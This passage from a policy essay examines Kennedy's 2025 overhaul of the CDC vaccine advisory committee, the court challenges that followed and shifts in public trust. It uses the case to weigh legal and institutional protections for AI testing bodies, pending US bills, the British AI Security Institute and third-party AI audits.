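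He also cited a 2009 report by the health department's inspector general, which found omissions in 97% of disclosure forms. Michigan Public (2025) explains that the report covered about 250 members across all 17 CDC advisory committees in 2007, and that many of the problems were clerical, such as information in the wrong section. At his confirmation hearing, Kennedy had made the much more serious claim that 97% of members had conflicts.

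The best evidence on the committee comes from *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025), which compared members' disclosures with attendance at 99 voting meetings from 2000 to 2024. The table shows the average share of members at a meeting who reported each kind of conflict.

| Reported conflict | 2000–2007 | 2008–2015 | 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
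| Any kind | 27.8% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
| Research support | 17.1% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| Consulting | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Stock, royalties or ownership | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Kennedy's complaint was fair in 2000, when the annual figure was 42.8%, but badly out of date by 2025. Most of the remaining conflicts were research grants, which USC Schaeffer Center's *Conflicts of Interest on CDC Vaccine Panel Were at Historic Lows* describes as generally less worrying than personal income. According to Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted*, only one of the 17 people Kennedy dismissed had reported potential conflicts, and she had stayed out of decisions on vaccines related to her research.

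These figures depend on what members chose to disclose. They also can't settle Kennedy's broader charge that even honest members worked in a system that rewarded agreement with the industry. But he was wrong to claim that the committee had never recommended against a vaccine. In 2016 it advised doctors not to use a nasal-spray flu vaccine that had worked poorly.

The health department also justified the dismissals by pointing out that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and that Trump's officials could not otherwise have chosen a majority until 2028 (HHS, 2025). It accused Biden's officials of trying to "lock in public health ideology". This reason explains the dismissal of the whole committee better than conflicts of interest do, because Kennedy could have removed only the members who had conflicts.

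### New members and new recommendations

Kennedy named the first eight replacements two days after the dismissals. They included Robert Malone, a biochemist who had worked on early mRNA technology and become a prominent critic of COVID-19 vaccines, and Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management. Pharmacy Times' *Department of Health and Human Services Reconstitutes ACIP, Removing 17 Sitting Members* quotes Kennedy as saying that all of them had committed to demanding "definitive safety and efficacy data" before recommending any new vaccine. Officials who ask for such a commitment in advance are choosing people partly for their conclusions, although most vaccine scientists would say they already meet that standard.

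The old selection process took about two years and involved an open call, reference letters and checks for conflicts of interest. Murphy estimated that Kennedy's process took less than four months, even on the most generous reading. Kennedy also removed representatives of medical societies from the work groups, calling their organizations "special interest groups".

Between May 2025 and January 2026, health officials and the new committee made five main changes.

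| Date | Change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | COVID-19 vaccine no longer recommended in pregnancy; individual decisions for children | Kennedy and the CDC, before the dismissals |
| June 2025 | No flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative | New committee |
| September 2025 | Individual decisions on COVID-19 vaccination for adults and children | New committee |
| December 2025 | Individual decisions on hepatitis B vaccination for babies whose mothers test negative | New committee, 8 to 3 |
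| January 2026 | Routine childhood vaccinations cut from 17 to 11 | Acting CDC director |

A routine recommendation makes vaccination the default, whereas "individual decisions" means the doctor and patient discuss whether to vaccinate. These discussions take up appointment time, and the change may suggest to parents that experts are unsure.

Officials made the largest change to the American vaccine schedule in January 2026, without going through the committee. Trump had told the health department to bring the schedule closer to those of other developed countries, and officials said they had consulted counterparts in Japan, Germany and Denmark. By then Kennedy had chosen every member of the committee, so the old members' conflicts of interest can't explain why officials left it out.

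Susan Monarez, whom the Senate confirmed as CDC director in July 2025, lost her job within a month. She later testified that Kennedy had demanded that she approve the committee's recommendations in advance, which he denied. If her account is accurate, the demand was a strong form of politicization, because the director's approval is the main check between the committee's vote and the vaccine schedule.

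### A court order and a committee that can't meet

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, Murphy ruled that they were likely to win on two points. Congress had written ACIP into so many laws that the CDC could not rewrite the schedule without it, and the new committee was probably not "fairly balanced", as the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires.

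He found that only six of the committee's 15 members at the time had meaningful experience with vaccines. He accepted that many of the others were experts in other fields, such as psychiatry, heart disease or emergency medicine. He asked whether members had the expertise that the committee's charter required, which is easier for a court to judge than whether their opinions are reasonable.

Murphy asked the government's lawyers whether a court could review a policy by the secretary of encouraging people to catch measles, and they said it could not. He disagreed because the relevant law requires the secretary to help states prevent communicable diseases.

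The medical societies could sue partly because Kennedy had removed them from the work groups, according to *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (Georgetown University Center for Children and Families, 2026). Their removal was the kind of concrete injury that the two rejected candidates for the Environmental Protection Agency's clean air committee had lacked.

Murphy put the January schedule on hold and blocked 13 appointees. The order also suspended every vote the new committee had taken in 2025, according to Medical Economics (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and Murphy called part of it a close call.

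The administration appealed only the block on the appointees. At a hearing on October 6, the chief appeals judge, David Barron, said that Murphy had not explained the legal justification for the block (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The objection has some force, because Murphy had criticized the qualifications of nine members by name, but his order also removed about four others whose expertise he had not faulted.

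The committee has not met since the ruling. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that officials feared the judge would block new appointees too. Kennedy could presumably have reduced that risk by choosing vaccine specialists through the usual process. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) reported in November that the department was accepting nominations until December 31.

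The delay has affected federal vaccine advice. In the same article, Walensky, the former CDC director, said nobody was updating the advice on seasonal respiratory vaccines or considering an extra early measles dose for infants during the current outbreak. She served under Biden, and the society that publishes IDSA Reporter is one of the groups suing Kennedy, but neither side disputes that the committee has stopped working. When Kennedy dismissed the 17 members, they warned that the vaccine program would lose "institutional knowledge and continuity", according to ABC News (2025).

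Officials have meanwhile looked for other ways to change vaccine policy. In June 2026 they gave the committee a new charter that, according to Walensky, narrows its role in recommending vaccines and puts more weight on other ways to prevent disease. Critics quoted in CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* fear that it will help Kennedy limit access. Trump also signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* describes the order as a response to a legal setback. The order may influence parents, but insurers' duty to cover vaccines depends on the committee's recommendations rather than the president's.

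### Did new advisers win back Republicans?

Kennedy argued that a "clean sweep" of the vaccine committee would restore public confidence in vaccine science. If he was right, trust in the CDC should have risen among Republicans, whose trust had fallen the most. But the new appointees could also lower Democrats' trust without restoring Republicans' trust.

In KFF's polls, the CDC seems to have lost trust among Democrats more than it regained trust among Republicans. KFF now asks how much people trust the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines, and the share with at least a fair amount of trust fell from 63% in September 2023 to 47% in January 2026. Among Democrats, it fell by 9 percentage points between September 2025 and January 2026, to 55%. Among Republicans, it was 43% in January, so a majority still didn't trust the agency a year after their party took charge of it.

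The gap between the parties had been much wider under Biden, when Democrats trusted the CDC far more than Republicans did. Kennedy had promised to restore public trust, but the gap narrowed largely because Democrats lost trust in the agency.

We can't attribute all of this loss of trust to the vaccine committee. KFF asks about the whole agency, which also went through mass layoffs and the dismissal of its director. Some Democrats would have lost trust in any agency under Trump, just as confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI shifted with the presidency. But Trump had been in office for eight months by September 2025, so his return can't easily explain the drop that followed. The hepatitis B vote and the cut to the childhood schedule both came between the two polls, which suggests Democrats were reacting at least partly to the new advice.

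Why more Republicans haven't regained trust in the CDC is less clear. Some may trust Kennedy but not the agency's career scientists. Others support vaccination and may dislike what he has done. Those who decided in 2020 that the CDC was unreliable may also have paid little attention to who has joined its committees since.

A government lawyer told Murphy that the administration wanted more people to get "consensus vaccines such as the measles vaccine". New members known for their doubts about vaccines could have been unusually persuasive in recommending these, just as a warning about AI is persuasive from someone who usually plays down its dangers. But the committee's main votes in 2025 narrowed or weakened recommendations, so skeptical parents heard little from it that would change their minds.

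### States, medical societies and independent reviewers

Other organizations soon began issuing their own advice. In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to coordinate vaccine recommendations, and northeastern states set up a similar collaboration. Several states also changed laws or rules that had tied pharmacists' powers or insurance coverage to ACIP.

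The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own childhood vaccine schedule in August 2025. Kennedy called it "corporate-friendly" and warned that doctors who departed from the CDC's list might lose their protection from lawsuits. Murphy accepted that changes to the schedule affect doctors' liability but did not decide how much a shift from routine vaccination to individual decisions would affect it.

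The Vaccine Integrity Project, based at the University of Minnesota, reviews the evidence the committee's work groups used to examine. It publishes its search methods so others can check how it reached its conclusions. This openness is valuable because the project has no legal authority and can influence doctors only by convincing them.

These substitutes preserved a good deal of continuity. A pediatrician who follows the academy can keep giving the vaccines the old committee recommended, and the main trade association of health insurers said its members would continue to cover them until the end of 2026. But a medical society can't add a vaccine to the Vaccines for Children list, so its advice is least useful to the low-income families who depend on that program. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, told the conference covered by IDSA Reporter that the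 societies' work was a "Band-Aid" and that they lacked the resources to replace the committee. His assessment is credible because his own organization is one of the substitutes.

Rival advice also causes problems. By early 2026, parents could find one schedule from the CDC, another from their pediatrician and perhaps a third from their state. Doctors told the court they were spending unpaid time explaining the differences. At the same conference, Demetre Daskalakis, a physician who had been a senior CDC official, advised clinicians to check what they read on the agency's website against other sources. That is sensible if the site has become unreliable, but patients who get used to doubting the CDC may keep doubting it after its advice improves.

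The state alliances could also give vaccine advice a stronger party label. Almost all of their members have Democratic governors, while Florida's Republican administration announced in the same month that it wanted to end vaccine mandates. A Republican parent may trust a local pediatrician but discount a vaccine schedule announced by the governor of California. The medical societies can probably reach people in both parties more easily, though Kennedy's attacks on them may weaken that advantage.

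The substitutes seem worth the confusion while the federal committee can't meet. Most of them repeated advice that doctors already knew, so the federal change was the main source of the confusion. The substitutes would be harder to defend if they kept competing with a properly appointed committee.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

No AI advisory body has anything like this committee's legal effect. When officials stopped the US testing institute from publishing reports on leading American models, no insurer or hospital lost a legal right as a result. Fewer people also have grounds to sue over such a decision. Doctors could show a judge that the new schedule made them work unpaid hours, but a researcher who wanted to read an unpublished AI test would struggle to prove a similar harm.

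Making an advisory panel's recommendations legally binding might not protect the panel better. In *Scheduling Order*, Murphy (2026) asked both sides, before he ruled, whether FACA applied to the vaccine committee. The Supreme Court had said that a comparable health panel stopped being an advisory committee when Congress made its recommendations binding. Both sides agreed that FACA applied to the vaccine committee. But if Congress made an AI panel's findings binding, the government could argue that FACA no longer required the panel to be balanced or meet in public.

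Patients can also ask a doctor they know which vaccine schedule to follow. AI has no profession with comparable public standing. Britain's AI Security Institute is perhaps the nearest equivalent to the medical societies, but it depends on companies for access to unreleased models.

Few people know of the US testing institute, so a sudden loss of public trust is less likely, but that obscurity may not last. ACIP had influenced for decades what insurers paid for and which vaccines children received, yet it was "largely unknown to the public until recently", according to Loma Linda University Institute for Health Policy and Leadership. Within a few months of the dismissals, governors were forming alliances to avoid relying on ACIP's advice.

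## Institutional rules that protect technical advice

The vaccine committee had most of the protections that people now propose for AI advisers. Several federal laws gave it a role, its members served overlapping terms and disclosed their interests, and it voted in public. These protections did not stop Kennedy from dismissing all 17 members, but the same laws later allowed a judge to suspend the new vaccine schedule. Rules can therefore limit what officials do after dismissing advisers, even if they don't prevent the dismissals.

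### Statutes, terms, disclosure and publication

An advisory body is harder to abolish if a statute requires it. The Department of Homeland Security could abolish its AI board because Congress had never required one. The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress did require, outlasted the change of president. But its statute doesn't stop officials from leaving seats empty or keeping the list of members off the website.

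Fixed terms are meant to let advisers give unwelcome advice without fear of losing their seats, and staggered terms prevent one administration from choosing everyone at once. Staggering also removes an excuse for dismissing advisers. The health department defended its dismissals by pointing out that Biden's officials had appointed 13 of the 17 vaccine advisers in a single year. But a fixed term gives little protection if an official can end it early. Some of the Environmental Protection Agency's advisers had two or three years left in their terms when Trump's appointees dismissed them.

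Splitting the appointments among several people makes it harder for one official to pack a panel. Congress did this with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which worked from 2018 to 2021. Members of Congress from both parties chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and two cabinet secretaries chose the rest. The commission continued through a change of president and finished its work, but it was temporary and tested no models.

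Disclosure rules deal with hidden conflicts of interest. They worked fairly well at the vaccine committee, where 24 years of declarations let researchers show that Kennedy's complaint was out of date, but they didn't protect the members from an official who acted on the complaint anyway. Disclosure also has a drawback in a small field like AI risk, because officials can use the declarations to screen people by their associations.

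The obvious way to stop officials from suppressing technical advice is to require its publication. The Federal Advisory Committee Act comes close to requiring this of outside panels, but the records of the Energy Department's climate group were released through a lawsuit only after the group's report had appeared. No similar requirement covers the US testing institute, so officials could halt its reports on leading American models without breaking any law.

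### Removal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the past century, Congress could also protect some officials by forbidding the president to dismiss them without a good reason. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democrats. He told them their service was inconsistent with his priorities and didn't accuse them of misconduct.

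In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises it on the president's behalf must be removable at will. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

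The Court left some room for exceptions, noting that not every office Congress creates has executive power and mentioning the Federal Reserve as a possible special case. On the same day, it ruled in another case that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official the chance to argue against her dismissal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). *The End of the Independent Agency*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, suggests that removal protections may still be allowed for bodies that only investigate and report.

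The US institute might qualify, since it tests models and advises but can't regulate anyone. However, it belongs to a department whose head answers to the president, and the Court wrote that everyone within the president's "general administrative control" must be removable. The argument for protection would also weaken if Congress made the tests compulsory, as Senator Cantwell proposes, or let the institute block a release. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving the institute more power and making its director hard to dismiss.

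Ordinary scientists have separate civil-service protections, although ABA Journal reports that lawyers are already discussing whether the ruling's logic could extend to them.

Congress could instead put a testing office in the legislative branch. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* suggests that the decision may not apply to agencies in that branch. The president couldn't dismiss the office's director, but the office would depend on Congress for funding.

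### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress had an office of this kind for more than two decades. A 1972 law created the Office of Technology Assessment to explain technical subjects to legislators. Several authorities shared the power to make appointments, and a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, chose the director for a six-year term. The office consulted panels of outside experts and regularly published reports, which usually set out several options without recommending one.

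Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, having promised to cut the legislature's own spending. They stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which was enough to close it in September 1995, and never repealed the law that created it.

Some conservatives had disliked the office since the 1980s, when it published doubts that President Reagan's planned missile defense would work. Democratic senator Edward Kennedy had been its first chairman, and critics had accused it of serving him. So a party label probably played some part in the closure. But the office cost only about $22 million a year and had few defenders among voters, which made it easy to cut. Legislators also complained that its studies took too long. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, led an attempt to save it.

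The equal board ensured that neither party controlled the reports, but it didn't ensure that a new majority would consider them worth paying for. The closure suggests that a law and a bipartisan board would not protect the US institute well without reliable funding and members of both parties who use its findings. The Government Accountability Office now does some of the old office's work. It has the advantage that Congress also needs it for audits, and its head serves a 15-year term.

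### What the bills would change

Most of the current bills would give the US institute a firmer legal basis, and their sponsors come from both parties.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Obernolte, with five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors | Puts the institute in statute | House Science Committee approved it on June 25, 2026 |
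| Future of AI Innovation Act | Republicans Young and Blackburn, Democrats Cantwell and Hickenlooper | Puts the institute in statute and creates testbeds with national laboratories | Reintroduced in the Senate on February 26, 2026 |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Lieu, a California Democrat | Includes the institute in a much wider bill | House text dated April 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Three Republicans and three Democrats | Creates an AI security office and compulsory audits | Referred to two House committees on July 23, 2026 |

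The details come from *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (American Institute of Physics, 2026), *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* (Senate Commerce Committee), *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Representative Obernolte's office, 2026).

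The bill that has advanced furthest would not have prevented most of what happened to the institute in 2026. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to appoint a qualified director within three months, but it would give the director no fixed term and no protection from removal. Under it, Lutnick could have dropped Collin Burns just as easily. The law would also expire after five years, so the institute's survival would come up for debate again under another president.

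The bill lets the director release an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". This is a little better than having no rule on publication, because if the White House ordered another pause, the director could point out that Congress had left the decision to the director. But a director whom the secretary can dismiss is unlikely to insist. The bill also forbids the institute to publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, which could give companies a veto over much of a report on their own models.

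The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much stricter with companies, which would have to publish the results of their assessments of catastrophic risk, explain each redaction and send the government an unredacted copy. Obernolte is the lead sponsor of both bills, so he would be asking for more openness from AI companies than from the government's own testers. A similar rule for the institute, with a deadline and a written reason for anything withheld, would meet Senator Budd's request for publication "to the extent possible" and still protect secrets.

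Other parts of the first bill would help more. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, and would take part in any White House process on AI policy. That would give the institute influence without moving its leaders to the White House. The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal hiring rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. Better pay would make the institute less dependent on people whose salaries come from donors, although looser hiring rules would also give the secretary more freedom to pick favorites.

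Industry supports a stronger institute. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office, includes an endorsement by the Software & Information Industry Association, and ABC News reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money. Companies have an interest in a competent tester that can't regulate them, so this support might shrink if the tests became compulsory.

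Despite broad support, Congress hasn't passed a law. The 2024 version of the Senate bill cleared committee but didn't make it into the annual defense bill, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). St. George reported in mid-September that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon (*AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, 2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it with Democrats in the majority.

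### Why Britain's institute has been more stable

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the British institute in November 2023. Labour won the July 2024 election, kept the institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. DSIT, the British department for science and technology, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and reached access agreements with the major developers. The institute released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025.

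| | US institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Founding government | Democratic | Conservative |
| Own statute | No | No |
| Regular yearly budget | $10 million | About eight times as much |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British total | Over 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Leadership | Acting director since July 2026 | Interim director in early 2026 |
| Reports on leading American models | Few since late 2024; paused in June 2026 | Findings appear in developers' own documents |
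| Status of staff | Federal employees, usually with a year's probation | Civil servants |

Britain's formal protections are weak. The institute is part of a government department, and a minister could rename it, shrink it or close it without a new law, as in the United States. The institute has also had leadership gaps. Its interim director in early 2026 was Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*.

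British law probably helps protect technical advice by requiring departments to choose most civil servants on merit through open competition. These officials normally stay when the government changes. An American career scientist has fairly similar protection after probation, but the Commerce Secretary names the institute's leaders. A new British minister has fewer posts to fill than a new Commerce Secretary and less opportunity to screen people.

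Agreement between the parties seems to matter more. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, used to lead governance work at OpenAI, joined the government under the Conservatives, and became the prime minister's AI adviser under Labour. Nothing in British law guaranteed that. Neither party had treated AI safety researchers as opponents, so neither had a reason to remove her. The institute hasn't yet faced a hostile government, so we can't tell how much its civil-service status would protect it.

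### The International AI Safety Report

Governments can also share control of advice so that no single government can dismiss the advisers. The International AI Safety Report, which reviews published research on the risks of advanced AI, has an advisory panel with nominees from about 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The panel comments on drafts, but the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, and the other writers decide its content. The report makes no policy recommendations, which gives governments with different policies less to object to.

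The United States took part in the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, but did not back the second, which was still published in February 2026. A purely American panel could hardly have survived the loss of American support. International backing allowed the report to continue, but an American official who doesn't want its advice can now ignore it as a foreign document.

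The report still has single points of failure. Britain chose its chair, Bengio, who is well known for his own warnings about AI, and the British institute provides the secretariat. The writers also depend largely on what companies and researchers have published and can't test unreleased models, so the report could replace an advisory committee more easily than an evaluation institute.

### What experts can do themselves

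Experts can reduce the risk of being labeled partisan without new legislation. The most common way is to talk about "security" instead of "safety." Britain put "security" in its AI institute's name, and the AI Security and Innovation Act would do the same for the American institute. The word may appeal to conservatives who associate "safety" with speech codes and regulation.

Critics say the change narrows what gets studied, and good evidence supports them. When the UK government renamed its institute, it announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the United States, the House bill lists seven threats that the director must address, including data leakage and stolen models. Most are things people do to AI systems rather than things the systems do on their own. Loss of control isn't excluded, because the bill lets the director evaluate any relevant system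 and the committee added autonomous AI research, but a director with a small budget will naturally start with the listed threats.

Another drawback of the security label, which its supporters mention less often, is that security work is normally secret. Once officials treat a model's abilities as a security matter, intelligence agencies have a stronger claim to run the tests, and withholding the results becomes easier to justify. Officials gave security as the reason for the 2026 pause. Researchers who adopt the label may therefore gain Republican support but lose the right to publish.

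Recruiting from both parties makes it harder to dismiss a group as partisan. The Horizon Institute was still dismissed that way, though it had placed fellows with senators from both parties. Choosing scientists by party also requires asking about their politics, and since American academics lean left, a strict quota would exclude many of the best candidates. It may be more practical to look for people who have worked for officials of both parties, or to present findings to both parties' staff at the same time. Some Republicans supported the academics who testified on Colorado's facial recognition bill, though that bill was also easier to agree on.

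Publishing methods in advance answers the charge that testers chose whatever made their side look good. The US institute did this before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its critics had to argue about the benchmarks themselves. But developers may train their models to pass a published test. Britain's institute partly avoids this with Inspect, its open-source testing software, which lets outsiders examine and rerun the test code while testers keep some of the questions private. AI testing methods also go out of date quickly, so a team that has committed to an old test may miss risks that have emerged since.

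Staying out of campaigns has the best experimental support, given how much trust *Nature* lost among Trump supporters by endorsing Biden. Experts who abstain give up an ordinary right of citizens, perhaps even when a candidate threatens to close their institute. They can still support a policy such as compulsory testing, which probably damages their credibility much less. But they may be given a partisan label because of their employer's choices, as a researcher at Anthropic might be because of the company's political donations.

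### Outside auditors

Private auditors could take over some of the work from politicians. Illinois has gone furthest with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). From January 2028, large developers of the most advanced models must have an outside auditor check every year whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks, which are documents explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks. Developers must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

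The law had wide support. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes its sponsors as broadly bipartisan, and Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the state House passed it 110 to 0. Tech Jacks Solutions also reports that a trade association objected that no credible market for such audits exists yet. That objection is reasonable. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and most people with that competence have worked for the companies they would audit.

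The developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes rules that bar any other financial connection between the two and any payment that depends on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious kind of bribery, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading.

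The FRONTIER Act would copy much of the Illinois audit and add a second check for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, which is harder and more useful than checking whether it follows its own plan. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften the findings first.

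The bill also gives verifiers a reason to be strict, because a verifier could lose its license if a model it approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether auditors were still independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

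But licensing brings back political control. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would decide which verifiers were independent enough. An official hostile to effective altruism could reject a non-profit because of its donors while accepting a firm whose founders had invested in AI. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licenses, which might make such a decision more embarrassing, but an official could also choose the panels' members.

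The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether a private market for AI testing is worth building. It argues that, with only about five leading developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than private ones. They would certainly be more independent of the companies, but voters who distrust the president's appointees might still prefer a private auditor. When Navigator asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI, experts outside both government and industry came first.

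Developers could also pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, so that auditors would have no incentive to be lenient to win the next contract. Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act's audit rules remove that incentive. Congress would have to decide who assigns the auditors. If that person worked for the executive branch and could license or assign auditors with legal effect, *Trump v. Slaughter* would probably let the president dismiss that person at will.
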